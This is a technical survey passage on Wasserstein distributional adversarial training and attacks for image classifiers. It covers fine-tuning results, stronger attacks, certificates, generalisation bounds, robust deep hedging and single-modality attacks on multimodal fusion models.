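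## Fine-tuning robust networks against Wasserstein attacks

ADT, DALE and PRL keep every altered image within the pointwise budget. WRM lets some images move further, but the trainer cannot choose the total budget in advance. In a 2025 follow-up to their work on W-PGD, Bai and colleagues train directly against an order-2 attacker with a chosen budget. They fine-tune networks that are already robust, continuing their training for at most 20 epochs, or passes through the training data.

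### TRADES with a shared budget

The method replaces the pointwise attacker in TRADES with an order-2 attacker. The objective can take the form

$$\min_\theta\Big\{\mathbf{E}_P\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\beta\max_{\pi}\mathbf{E}_\pi\big[L(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x'))\big]\Big\},\qquad \big(\mathbf{E}_\pi\|x'-x\|^2\big)^{1/2}\le\delta.$$

Here π is a transport plan that starts from the data and pairs each original image $x$ with its altered version $x'$. The penalty compares the network's outputs on the two versions, so the attacked distribution alone would not be enough. Bui and colleagues solved the same problem by giving the attacker two copies of each image.

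Under the new constraint, the network trains on stronger attacks where its loss is steep and weaker attacks where it is flat. In the earlier example of four images with gradient norms 1, 1, 3 and 5, an order-2 attacker moves the steepest image five times as far as the flattest, whereas ordinary TRADES sets the same limit for all four.

### One loss for the attack and another for learning

Bai and colleagues use ReDLR to find the altered images and cross-entropy to update the network. ReDLR is zero on misclassified images, which saves the attacker's budget but would make it a poor training loss.

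Suppose the network gives the correct class a score of 4 and two wrong classes scores of 6 and 1. ReDLR is flat here, so the network learns nothing from its mistake. Cross-entropy falls by about 0.88 per unit increase in the correct score. If the 4 and 6 are swapped, so that the network is right, cross-entropy falls by only 0.12 per unit. Cross-entropy therefore suits training because it gives the most weight to images that the network gets wrong.

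Because the attack and the penalty use different losses, the attack no longer solves the maximisation in the objective. It searches for images that the network misclassifies, while the penalty measures how much the output changes. If the network already misclassifies an image, the ReDLR gradient is zero and the attack leaves the image unchanged, even though moving it might change the output substantially.

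Cross-entropy is also an imperfect stand-in for errors. In the latest version of their paper, now titled *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le and colleagues prove that one network can have a lower worst-case cross-entropy than another yet make far more errors. Suppose one network misclassifies every attacked image but always gives the correct class a probability just under one half. Its loss is about 0.7. Another network gives the correct class 20% and each of the nine wrong classes about 9%, so it classifies every image correctly, but its loss is 1.6.

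Their theorem covers every order and every budget above zero, and it applies to DLR as well as cross-entropy. It shows that such pairs of networks exist, but not how common they are. When Le and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with eight other networks on the CIFAR-10 test set, one of the eight had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 under attack, at orders 1, 2 and infinity. A fall in the training objective is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and only measuring accuracy directly can show whether fine-tuning helped.

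### Dividing the budget among batches

W-PGD needs the whole dataset at every step to compute Υ, the root mean square of the gradient norms, and to project the changes back into the Wasserstein ball. With 50,000 training images and 20 steps, an exact attack would need a million gradients for every update of the network. At 128 images per batch, an epoch has 391 updates and would need 391 million gradients, compared with one million if W-PGD could attack each batch separately.

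Bai and colleagues make the batches nearly independent with an approximation:

1. Estimate Υ from 10% of the training data.
2. Take a batch and give it a share of the total budget.
3. Run 20 attack steps on the batch, keeping its changes within that share.
4. Hold the altered images fixed and update the network.

A batch's fair share follows from the first-order rule, under which each image moves in proportion to its gradient norm. If $\Upsilon_B$ is the root mean square of the gradient norms in batch $B$, the images in that batch should move by a root mean square distance of

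$$\delta_B=\delta\,\frac{\Upsilon_B}{\Upsilon}.$$

Suppose the four images above form two batches, one with gradient norms 1 and 1 and the other with 3 and 5. Υ is 3, and $\Upsilon_B$ is 1 for the first batch and about 4.1 for the second. With an overall budget of 1, the batches get budgets of 0.33 and 1.37, and the average loss rises by 3, the same as if the attacker attacked all four images together. If each batch had a budget of 1, the average loss would rise by only 2.56, slightly more than the 2.5 from a pointwise attack.

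With large, well-shuffled batches, the division matters much less because the batches resemble each other. If the squared gradient norms have a standard deviation of twice their mean, $\Upsilon_B$ for a batch of 128 typically differs from $\Upsilon$ by about 9%. Equal budgets would reduce the attacker's rise in loss by only about 0.4%. The estimate of $\Upsilon$ from 5,000 images would typically be off by 1.4%. Both errors would be larger if a few images had far steeper losses than the rest.

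The approximation still restricts the attacker, who can no longer move budget between images in different batches during the 20 steps. If an attack flips the predictions for most of one batch with little of its budget, it cannot use the remainder on another batch.

The method can update the whole network or only its last layer. In a WRN-28-10, a common network for CIFAR-10, the last layer turns 640 features into ten class scores and has 6,410 of about 36 million parameters. Fine-tuning it can change how much weight each feature gets, but not how easily an attacker can disturb the features. It also saves less computation than the parameter count suggests, because each of the 20 attack steps still has to backpropagate through the entire network to compute a gradient with respect to the pixels.

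### Results on five networks

Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with a budget of 8/255, using only the 50,000 original training images. The models include networks by Gowal and colleagues, Cui and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues. The table gives each model's change in accuracy in percentage points. Distributional accuracy is measured under an order-2 Wasserstein attack, and pointwise accuracy under PGD.

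| Network | Distributional accuracy | Pointwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7.54 | +2.95 |
| 2 | +9.66 | +1.98 |
| 3 | +1.15 | −3.05 |
| 4 | +4.86 | −2.21 |
| 5 | +3.79 | −1.43 |

In every case, fine-tuning raises distributional accuracy, by 5.4 points on average, but lowers clean accuracy. The clean accuracy of Gowal's network, for example, drops from 89.48% to 85.93%, so it misclassifies about 355 more of the 10,000 unperturbed test images.

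According to the abstract, fine-tuning improves distributional robustness while maintaining pointwise robustness. Pointwise robustness is maintained on average, falling by only 0.35 points, but not in three of the five networks, which lose between 1.4 and 3.1 points. With 10,000 test images, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of at most about 0.7 points, so the larger losses are unlikely to be due to chance. The third network is hard to count as a success, since it gains 1.15 points under one attack, loses 3.05 under the other and is less accurate on unchanged images.

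Fine-tuning against Wasserstein attacks can make a network less robust to pointwise attacks, even though the order-2 ball contains every pointwise attack with the same budget. The worst loss over the ball is only an upper bound on the pointwise loss, so lowering it need not lower the pointwise loss. Fine-tuning can reduce the damage from large changes to vulnerable images while making the network less resistant to full-size changes to images that the distributional attacker mostly leaves alone.

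The training data may also be partly responsible. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements are smaller for networks originally trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images. Fine-tuning such a network on 50,000 images could make it fit those images too closely and lose some of what it had learnt from the larger set. Adversarial training is prone to this problem, known as robust overfitting, where robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. Robust overfitting also occurs in Wasserstein training, and *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) is about reducing it.

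### Stronger attacks on the starting networks

The networks were trained against a version of W-PGD, and the distributional test used the same kind of attack. A network may do better on this test because it is more robust, with its errors now further from the data, or only because its errors have become harder for this particular attack to find.

In their latest experiments, Le and colleagues attacked the original RobustBench versions of Cui's and Wang's networks at order 2 and 8/255. They first improved W-PGD's results without changing how it searches. They ran it at the normal budget and at four times that budget. For each image that it caused the network to misclassify, they searched along the line back to the original for the nearest point that was still misclassified. They then divided the normal budget among these points to cause as many errors as possible. Finally, they replaced W-PGD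 with their own search, which moves towards several wrong classes separately and keeps the misclassified point nearest the original.

| Attack at order 2 | Cui's network | Wang's network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.16% | 92.44% |
| W-PGD | 50.96% | 52.34% |
| W-PGD with the budget divided afterwards | 39.06% | 39.26% |
| Le and colleagues' search | 35.17% | 34.73% |

W-PGD overestimates the accuracy of these two networks by at least 15.8 and 17.6 points. Both figures exceed the largest gain from fine-tuning, 9.66 points. About three quarters of the overestimate disappears when the attacker uses W-PGD's own images but moves them no further than needed, so W-PGD's main fault is pushing images too far rather than in the wrong direction.

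The gains may still be real. The same attack measured each network before and after fine-tuning, so if it overestimated robustness by the same amount both times, the measured change would be correct. But the overestimate differs even between two similar networks. Wang's network is 1.4 points ahead of Cui's under W-PGD and 0.4 points behind it under the stronger search. A difference of 1.8 points would erase the third network's gain, though not those of the other four. After fine-tuning against W-PGD itself, the difference could be much larger.

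The ranking of two CIFAR-10 networks also reversed when the attack improved. In the earlier version of Le and colleagues' paper, Xu's network was more robust at order 1 than Bartoldson's, despite a much lower pointwise accuracy. In the latest version, Xu's network keeps 27.69% and Bartoldson's 28.53%.

Le and colleagues tested only the networks that RobustBench distributes, not the fine-tuned ones, but repeating their attack on the fine-tuned networks would take little time. On a WRN-28-10, their search took 13 to 14 minutes for all 10,000 test images on a single GPU, about half as long as W-PGD took at its two budgets. A clear improvement under this attack would be far better evidence than any further test with W-PGD.

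The pointwise results have a similar but smaller problem, because Bai and colleagues report accuracy under PGD and not under AutoAttack. For the original networks, the likely error is known. Under AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD, Cui's network has an accuracy of 70.54% and Wang's 70.21%. The strongest pointwise attack in Le and colleagues' comparison, Gao and colleagues' 2022 minimum-margin attack, lowers these to 67.84% and 67.46%. This gap of about 2.7 points is as large as most of the pointwise changes in the results table. If fine-tuning widened it, the gains of 2.95 and 1.98 points could shrink or disappear, and the three losses would be larger than reported.

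### Whether the shared budget explains the gains

Even if a stronger attack confirmed the improvement, its cause would remain unclear, because Bai and colleagues do not report a control in which the same networks get the same amount of extra training with ordinary TRADES. The fine-tuned networks have trained for longer than the originals, on a different mix of data, and with new settings for the learning rate and β. A larger β alone usually makes predictions more stable and lowers clean accuracy, and all five networks show both changes under the distributional attack.

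Another useful control would be ordinary TRADES with a larger pointwise budget, say 10/255 or 12/255. An order-2 attacker with a budget of 8/255 moves some images further than 8/255, so the network sees stronger attacks than before. The larger pointwise budget would also provide stronger attacks, without estimating Υ or dividing a budget. Bui and colleagues ran a similar check for their softened ball and found that a larger hard limit gave PGD training only a small part of the benefit. Their result makes it plausible that an uneven budget has some benefit beyond making attacks stronger, but their attacker could barely exceed the usual limit, whereas an order-2 attacker can go far beyond it.

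The two networks that improved on both measures are the best candidates for a real effect. They had the largest distributional gains of the five, and their pointwise accuracy also improved, so a simple trade-off between the two kinds of robustness would not explain the result. However, they may equally have been the networks with the most to gain from any further adversarial training. Giving the networks the same amount of training with ordinary TRADES would distinguish between these explanations.

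### Combining the two attackers

Since fine-tuning can reduce pointwise accuracy, Bai and colleagues also propose an objective that combines pointwise and distributional attacks. One way to write such an objective is to give TRADES two penalties:

$$\min_\theta\Big\{\mathbf{E}_P\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\beta_\infty R_\infty(\theta)+\beta_2R_2(\theta)\Big\}.$$

$R_\infty$ is the largest average change in output that a pointwise attacker can cause, and $R_2$ is the largest that an order-2 attacker can cause. Setting $\beta_2=0$ gives ordinary TRADES, and setting $\beta_\infty=0$ gives the distributional version.

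The pointwise penalty is still useful, even though exact maximisation would always make $R_2$ at least as large as $R_\infty$ at the same budget. In the example with four images, the order-2 attacker moves the two flattest images by only a third of the budget. With the pointwise penalty, the network also trains on full-size changes to those images. This requires a second attack on every batch, which roughly doubles the computation, and another weight to choose. There is also no reason to expect the combination to restore clean accuracy, since both penalties favour stable outputs over correct ones.

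Later work has so far improved the attack more than the training. *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2026) addresses the same waste that ReDLR was meant to prevent. Its attacker moves the data within a Wasserstein budget that keeps labels fixed, and an entropy term makes the problem easier to solve. The objective is a difference of two convex functions and penalises attacks that mainly raise the loss on images the network already gets wrong.

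Le and colleagues suggest using a smooth loss to search for altered images and the number of errors to decide how to share the attack budget among them. Training could do the same, but updating the network's parameters would still require a smooth loss, because small changes to the parameters do not change the number of errors and so do not show how to improve the network. No fine-tuning method of this kind appears to have results under WDA++ or its successor yet, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated Bai and colleagues' experiments.

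## Guarantees, and what carries over to new data

An attack gives only an upper bound on a network's worst-case accuracy, and a better attack may lower that bound. A certificate gives a lower bound, because it covers every attack within the budget.

Most certificates for distributional attacks give an upper bound on the average loss, not the number of errors. A bound on the cross-entropy can also limit the error rate, because a misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69. If no attack can raise the average loss above 0.2, the network misclassifies at most 0.2/0.69, or 29%, of the images. If the bound is above 0.69, the network could misclassify every image.

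### A certificate from the price of moving

Sinha and colleagues derive their certificate from the duality result behind their training method. For any budget δ and any price γ,

$$V(\delta)\le\gamma\delta^2+\mathbf{E}_P[\varphi_\gamma(x,y)].$$

Because this holds for any $\gamma$, computing the average of $\varphi_\gamma$ once, at the $\gamma$ used in training, gives a bound for every budget.

The tightness of the bound depends on the budget. For the two inputs with slopes 2 and 6 and a penalty of 1, the attacker's net gains averaged 5, so the average loss is certified to rise by at most $\delta^2+5$.

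| Budget | Certified rise | True worst rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.5 |
| √5 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 21 | 17.9 |
| 10 | 105 | 44.7 |

The certificate is exact only at √5, the budget the simulated attacker used. Sinha and colleagues' certificate for networks is also tight at the budget reached in training.

The proof also requires the true maximum of $J(x',y)-\gamma\|x'-x\|^2$ for each image. If the gradient search stops at a lower peak, $\varphi_\gamma$ comes out too small and the sum may no longer be an upper bound. When the loss is not smooth enough or the penalty $\gamma$ is too low to rule this out, the computed value is, strictly speaking, only an estimate. The problem is worst for large budgets $\delta$, because the $\gamma$ that would give a tight bound is too low to guarantee a single peak, while a $\gamma$ high enough to guarantee one makes the term $\gamma\delta^2$ very large.

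### Bounds from the steepest slope

A simpler certificate uses the Lipschitz constant $L$, the fastest rate at which the loss can rise per unit of change, anywhere in the input space. At order 1,

$$V(\delta)\le V(0)+L\delta.$$

Moving an image by a distance $m$ raises its loss by at most $Lm$, and the moves average at most $δ$, so the average loss rises by at most $Lδ$. The bound also holds for higher-order Wasserstein balls, because they are smaller. If the attacker's objective includes a penalty of $L$ per unit of distance, moving an image can never increase that objective.

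The bound is useful only if $L$ is small. For a CIFAR-10 network with an average clean loss of 0.2 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the certified loss stays below 0.69 only if $L$ is below about 16. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the slope at an image is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's 3,072 entries, so those absolute values would have to average about 0.005 or less at every possible input, including inputs that look nothing like a photograph.

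The quickest way to bound $L$ is to multiply together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, but the result is often far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave both numbers unchanged, so the true factor is 1, but the bound is 2 × 2 = 4.

Even the exact constant can overstate the damage. Le and colleagues give an example with a single data point at $x=2$ and the loss

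$$\ell(x)=\begin{cases}|x| & \text{if } |x|\le1,\\ \tfrac12|x|+\tfrac12 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The steepest slope is 1, so the certificate allows a rise of δ. The true worst rise is δ/2 at every budget, because the steep part is between −1 and 1, where the loss is lower than at the starting point.

#### ReLU networks

For ReLU networks, Le and colleagues prove a lower bound to go with the upper one. Such a network is made of flat pieces. As long as the same ReLUs are active, its class scores are linear functions of the input, with a fixed matrix of slopes $J_D$ for each activation pattern $D$. With cross-entropy, the constant in their upper bound is

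$$L=2^{1/r}\max_D\|J_D\|_{r\to s},$$

where the ℓr norm measures changes to the input, the ℓs norm is its dual, and $\|J_D\|_{r\to s}$ is the largest change in the scores per unit of change in the input. The factor in front comes from the cross-entropy. If the network gives all the probability to one wrong class, the loss rises by one unit for each unit that this class's score gains and for each unit that the correct score loses. For ℓ2 changes, the length of that pair of slopes is √2.

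The lower bound uses a smaller constant, the fastest rate at which one class's score can gain on another's along a direction that stays within the same linear piece forever. The direction must be endless because an order-1 attacker can move a thousandth of an image's weight a thousand times as far as the budget δ. This raises the average loss by about the slope times δ, but only if the loss keeps rising at the same rate over the whole distance. In the one-dimensional example, the slope far out is 1/2, which equals the true rate.

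The two bounds are equal if, for the steepest activation pattern, the largest change in the scores consists of one class gaining at another's expense, and the input direction that produces this change never leaves the flat piece. Le and colleagues give an example of this in a network with two inputs, two classes and eight hidden units. Each unit divides the input plane with a line, and eight lines make at most 37 pieces, so a program can check them all. A network for photographs has far too many pieces to check, and Le and colleagues call the full search for the lower bound impractical. They suggest checking only the patterns that occur at the data points, which gives a weaker lower bound.

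The upper bound remains valid for images, but the proof that it is tight does not apply to them. The lower bound used in that proof relies on moving a small amount of probability mass very far, and pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

#### Smooth networks and transformers

Le and colleagues state a similar pair of bounds for networks with smooth activations, replacing the maximum over patterns with the steepest slope at any input. Their lower bound omits the ReLU version's condition that the slope must continue, and without such a condition it cannot hold for every smooth network. Suppose a wrong class leads the correct one by tanh(x), and the only data point is at $x=-10$. The steepest slope is 1, at $x=0$, so the theorem implies that an attack with budget δ can raise the loss by at least δ. However, the loss can rise by at most 1 in total, and most of that rise requires moving the point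 by about 10. The attacker therefore gains only about 0.08 per unit of budget, a twelfth of what the theorem implies. The smooth bound seems to need the same condition.

The upper bound does not have this problem, but it can be extremely loose. For a common type of transformer, its explicit version grows like $n^{H/2}$, where $n$ is the size of the input and $H$ is the number of layers. With an input of size 200 and 12 layers, that factor alone is about $6\times10^{13}$.

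### A fast estimate of accuracy

Bai and colleagues bound the accuracy itself, using averages that take about as long to compute as a single attack step. Write $A$ for the clean accuracy, $A_\delta$ for the accuracy under the worst attack, and $W$ for the average loss on the images that the network misclassifies without an attack. Their result is

$$\frac{A_\delta}{A}\ge\frac{W-V(\delta)}{W-V(0)}+o(\delta).$$

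The formula follows if the attack only moves images from the correct group to the misclassified one and leaves each group's average loss unchanged. If $C$ is the average loss on correctly classified images, then $V(0)=AC+(1-A)W$, and the loss after the attack is $A_\delta C+(1-A_\delta)W$. Subtracting each loss from $W$ gives $A(W-C)$ and $A_\delta(W-C)$, whose ratio is the one in the formula.

For example, suppose a network has 90% accuracy, with an average loss of 0.2 on the images it gets right and 2.2 on the ones it gets wrong, or 0.4 overall. If an attack raises the overall loss to 0.7, the ratio is 1.5/1.8, or 83%, and the estimated accuracy is 75%.

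To avoid running a full attack, Bai and colleagues approximate $V(\delta)$ in two ways, with the first-order formula $V(0)+\delta\Upsilon$ and by measuring the loss after one attack step. The lower of the two resulting figures gives a lower bound, and the accuracy after that one step gives an upper bound. For 100 images and a WRN-28-10, computing both bounds took 0.55 seconds, compared with 401 seconds for AutoAttack. For the larger WRN-70-16, it took 1.46 seconds, compared with 2,369.

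These bounds are estimates, not certificates. Under pointwise attacks at 8/255, the computed lower bound for some RobustBench networks is above their measured accuracy. A true lower bound could not be, because measured accuracy is never below the worst case. The theorem does not rule this out because it holds in the limit of small budgets, and nobody knows the size of the error term $o(\delta)$ at a particular budget. Bai and colleagues warn against using the bounds outside the linear range, where the first-order formula underestimates the loss under pointwise attacks and so overestimates the accuracy.

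A less obvious cause is the assumption that the average losses of the two groups stay the same. An attacker who wants errors pushes images just across the decision boundary, where their loss is far below that of a typical mistake. In the example, each flipped image's loss rises from 0.2 to 2.2 under the formula. If it rises only to 0.8, the same 0.3 increase in average loss is enough to flip half the dataset, and accuracy falls to 40% rather than 75%.

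The formal assumption is also too strict to hold in practice. It requires that no attack within the budget shifts either group by a distance comparable to δ. But an attacker can push nearly every correctly classified image by the full δ in the same direction without changing how any of them is classified, which shifts the whole group by δ.

The estimates may still be useful for quickly screening many networks at small budgets, where Bai and colleagues found them reliable. But for order-2 attacks, they tested the bounds against W-PGD, and later attacks have proved much stronger.

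### From training images to new ones

The bounds so far apply to a fixed set of images, but Wasserstein balls can also be used to bound the loss on new ones. Let $\hat P$ be the training set and $P$ the distribution it came from. If the distance between them is at most ε, the ball of radius ε around $\hat P$ contains $P$. The average loss on new images therefore cannot exceed the worst loss over that ball, which robust training keeps low. The ball only has to cover the difference between $\hat P$ and $P$ that arises from random sampling, so the argument doesn't involve an attacker.

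The weakness of the argument is the size of the ball. Bai and colleagues use a standard result for $N$ images with $n$ values each:

$$\mathbf{E}\big[W_p(\hat P,P)\big]\le K N^{-1/n},$$

where $K$ depends on the order and on $n$. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with $n=3{,}072$, the factor $N^{-1/n}$ is about 0.9965. Going from one image to 50,000 thus lowers the bound by about a third of one per cent. Halving it would take $2^{3072}$ images, a number with 925 digits.

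The bound on the probability that the distance exceeds ε, $K\exp(-KN\varepsilon^n)$, is equally weak. With ε = 8/255, the term $N\varepsilon^n$ is about $10^{-4614}$, so the exponential is practically 1 unless $K$ is extremely large. Bai and colleagues use this bound to prove that test accuracy is probably at least the training accuracy times their fast estimate, up to an error term. They leave experiments on these guarantees to future work.

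The rate is slow because a new photograph differs in many pixels from every photograph in the training set, so matching the two distributions requires long moves. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so the true rate may be faster. But even if they varied in only 30 independent ways, 50,000 images would lower the factor by just 30%.

#### Guarantees that avoid the dimension

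A guarantee only requires the networks under consideration to have nearly the same average loss on both distributions, which is much easier to achieve than making the distributions close in every respect. Gao's 2022 work on Wasserstein DRO uses this weaker requirement. Bai and colleagues note that its guarantee does not depend on the dimension, for losses with a bounded slope and data with few extreme values. Errors in averages typically shrink like $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.0045 for 50,000 images.

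The guarantee that Birrell and Shen prove for softened costs is of this kind. Let $v$ be the lowest worst-case loss that any network in the class can reach on the full distribution, and $\hat v$ the same for the training set. The probability that $v$ exceeds $\hat v$ by at least $2D_N+\varepsilon$ is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2\varepsilon^2N}{\beta^2}\Big),$$

and the same limit applies in the other direction. Here β is the largest possible loss, and $D_N$ measures how varied the class of networks is. A related theorem covers the network that training actually produces. With high probability, its worst-case loss on the full distribution is within about $4D_N$ of the best achievable, plus any error from imperfect training.

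The part that comes from chance is small. With losses capped at 10 and 50,000 images, ε has to be only 0.055 to bring the probability down to 5%. The complexity term is much larger. It is $12/\sqrt N$ times an integral that grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, if one simply counts them. For a WRN-28-10 with 36 million parameters, this makes $D_N$ about 300 times the largest possible loss. Finer measures of complexity may give better figures, but on this count the guarantee avoids a hopeless dependence on the number of pixels only to depend on the size of the network, which makes it too loose to be useful. Guarantees for ordinary training have the same problem.

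The theorem is more informative about how much robust training weakens the guarantee. The guarantee is only slightly weaker than for ordinary training, because λ acts like one additional parameter for some softened costs and like a few for others. The bounds also do not get worse as the ball shrinks, unlike an earlier bound for fixed balls, which contains the factor $r^{-(p-1)}$, where $r$ is the size of the ball and $p$ is the order. For $p = 2$ and $r = 8/255$, this factor is about 32.

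A small difference between two upper bounds does not mean that the actual gaps are similar, and the theorem does not rule out robust overfitting.

### Which shifts a Wasserstein ball contains

These guarantees assume that new images come from the same source as the training images. If the source changes, the ball still gives protection as long as the new distribution lies inside it. A ball of radius 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm contains any change that shifts each pixel value by at most 8 brightness steps, such as faint sensor noise or a slight change in exposure.

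It also contains rare, drastic changes, and the order determines how many. At order 1, one image in 32 can turn into any other image of the same class. At order 2, about one in 1,000 can, and at order infinity none can. A low order therefore suits a camera that occasionally fails completely, while a high order suits one that is always slightly noisy.

Many ordinary shifts fall outside the ball. Photographs taken at night differ from daytime ones by large amounts in nearly every pixel. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel hardly changes it for a person, but the values along sharp edges can change by almost their full range. Changing the class frequencies, even from 50% cats to 51%, puts the new distribution at an infinite distance because examples with different labels are treated as infinitely far apart, although no single image looks any different. The ball also excludes any change in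 what the labels mean.

A different transport cost can add some of these shifts to the set of distributions the attacker can choose from. Birrell and Shen let the attacker reweight images as well as move them, which covers changes in class frequency. Sinha and colleagues point out that an infinite cost for changes outside a chosen part of the input, such as a small region of an image, would restrict the attacker to that part.

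To prepare models for unfamiliar domains, Volpi and colleagues measured distance between features deep inside the network instead of between pixels, so two images with very different colours could still count as close if their features were similar. Their method trains a model, uses Sinha and colleagues' penalised search to create images that are difficult for it, adds these to the training set and repeats. With training data from only one source, this improved digit recognition and the labelling of parts of street scenes in several unfamiliar domains. The results support robust training as a way of preparing for new domains, but they do not test the pixel-based ball that most of the attacks and certificates use. The guarantee also becomes harder to interpret, because the features that define the distance come from the network itself.

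### Hedging with few data

Financial data provide a test closer to the theory. The seller of an option owes a payment that depends on the future price of a share, and can hedge, or reduce the risk, by trading the share in the meantime. In deep hedging, a neural network chooses how many shares to hold at each step. He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, trained such networks against an attacker with one budget for a whole set of price paths.

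He and colleagues simulated prices with the Heston model, in which both the price and its variability change at random, and used a loss that emphasises the worst outcomes. An ordinary network's loss rose from 1.93 to 2.45 under an attack with a budget of 0.1, and to 8.07 with a budget of 0.5. To see whether robust training also helps without an attacker, they trained networks on between 5,000 and 100,000 paths and tested them on a million new ones. Among networks trained on 5,000 paths, the mean loss was 6.21 and the highest 10.62 with ordinary training, compared with 2.86 and 3.60 with adversarial training. With large training sets, all the methods reached a loss of about 1.95.

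The out-of-sample argument predicts this pattern. When there are few data, the training set is further from the true distribution, so protection against nearby distributions helps more. But any method that prevents overfitting would produce a similar pattern, so comparing the Wasserstein attack with a standard remedy such as weight decay would help show whether the attack matters.

He and colleagues also tested the networks on a million paths from 100 altered versions of the model, with each parameter up to 10% higher or lower than in training. The results closely followed those on unaltered data. Adversarial training therefore helps under a mild shift, but most of its benefit seems to come from compensating for a small training set, since the same gain appears without any shift.

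He and colleagues' test on real prices involves a much larger shift. They trained the networks on simulated paths based on data up to 8 March 2020, then applied them to actual prices from 9 March, during the stock market crash at the start of the pandemic. One training set used fixed parameters from the preceding 250 days. The other followed an earlier robust method and drew parameters from the range seen since 2008. The table gives the profit or loss from hedging an option on each company's shares.

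| Training | Apple | Amazon | Berkshire Hathaway | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters, ordinary | −2.261 | −0.981 | −2.086 | −1.275 | −4.341 |
| Fixed parameters, adversarial | −0.579 | −0.291 | −0.127 | −0.459 | −0.564 |
| Varied parameters, ordinary | −0.830 | −0.849 | −0.281 | 0.026 | −0.223 |
| Varied parameters, adversarial | −0.739 | −0.860 | −0.294 | 0.199 | −0.144 |

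Adversarial training helps a great deal for all five companies when the parameters are fixed. When they are varied, it helps for three but does slightly worse for Amazon and Berkshire Hathaway, so the claim that it "consistently achieves better performance" is too strong. Each figure also comes from a single price path, and all five paths cover the same crash, which makes them closer to one observation than to five. For Google and Microsoft, varying the parameters helped more than adversarial training with fixed ones, presumably because the range since 2008 already included turbulent periods.

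### When adversarial training increases reliance on the wrong feature

Adversarial training can also make a network worse on shifted data. In Waterbirds, a standard dataset of bird photographs, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A classifier can do well in training by relying on the background (a spurious feature) rather than the bird (the core feature), but it then fails on a duck in a forest. Moayeri and colleagues reported in 2022 that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features. According to their analysis, this happens with ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, and with ℓ∞ attacks if the spurious feature has a larger scale than the core feature.

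Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find that ℓ∞ attacks can also have the opposite effect. They study linear classifiers with two Gaussian features. The core feature always agrees with the label, and the spurious one agrees with it in a fraction ζ of the training data. To make the mathematics manageable, they train one classifier on clean data, use it to perturb the data in a single step, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They compare the two on test data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label only half the time.

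With ℓ2 attacks, the second classifier is generally no better than the first and often worse. With ℓ∞ attacks, it is better when the spurious feature is moderately correlated with the label, regardless of which feature separates the classes more clearly. It is also better when the correlation is strong but the core feature separates the classes more clearly than the spurious one. If the correlation is strong and the spurious feature separates the classes more clearly, the second classifier is worse than the first with either kind of attack.

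A small calculation helps explain this. Suppose the core feature averages 1 in the direction of the correct label, and the spurious feature has size 2 but sometimes points the wrong way. If the spurious feature agrees with the label 60% of the time, its average is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2, or 0.4. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 reduces each average by 0.1, which is 10% of the core signal and 25% of the spurious one, so the new classifier should rely more on the core feature. If the spurious feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, its average is 1.8 and falls by only about 6%, so the new classifier should rely more on the spurious feature instead.

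An ℓ2 attack instead changes each feature in proportion to its weight in the classifier. The best clean classifier gives the spurious feature less weight than its average signal would suggest, so the attack removes a larger share of the core feature's signal than of the spurious feature's. In the example with 95% agreement, the share is about twice as large.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they perturbed the data afresh at each training step, as in standard adversarial training. However, all their experiments use linear classifiers on synthetic data with two features, and the theoretical comparison uses a very small budget of 0.01. Applying the result to photographs would require measuring how clearly the bird and the background each separate the classes, which Wang and colleagues say is difficult for real data.

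A shared budget might not solve the problem. A dataset with more ducks in forests differs from the training set mainly in how often each combination of object and background occurs. An attacker would have to replace whole backgrounds to produce this dataset by altering images, so a small ball based on pixel distance contains only a slight shift of this kind. Reweighting the training examples describes the change much more directly, as long as the training set has at least a few ducks in forests.

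## How one perturbed modality overturns a combined decision

A shared budget lets an attacker concentrate on the most vulnerable images in a dataset. An attacker facing a multimodal model can instead concentrate on one modality of each input, which is sometimes the only one within reach. For example, a printed pattern stuck on a road changes what a car's camera records but barely affects the LiDAR data. The other modalities still carry correct information, and the model's robustness depends on whether it uses that information.

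For a model with inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$, a single-modality attack on modality $i$ looks for the change $u$ that solves

$$\max_{\|u\|\le\delta_i}L\big(f_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_i+u,\dots,x_m),\,y\big).$$

The attacker changes only $x_i$, within a budget $\delta_i$. For text, where adding a small number makes no sense, the budget limits how many words the attacker may replace. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) averages this worst-case loss over the data. The amount by which this average exceeds the ordinary loss measures the model's sensitivity to modality $i$.

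### Three votes

Suppose a model chooses between two classes by averaging the scores from three modalities. Each modality's margin is its score for the correct class minus its score for the wrong one. Without an attack, all three margins are +3. An attacker then perturbs one modality and pushes its margin to −12. The mean margin is now −2, so the model picks the wrong class even though the other two modalities still favour the correct one.

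If the model first limits each margin to the range from −3 to 3, the attacked modality counts as −3, the mean is +1, and the answer is right. The model has the same information in both cases, so the wrong answer comes from the unlimited influence of each modality on the average.

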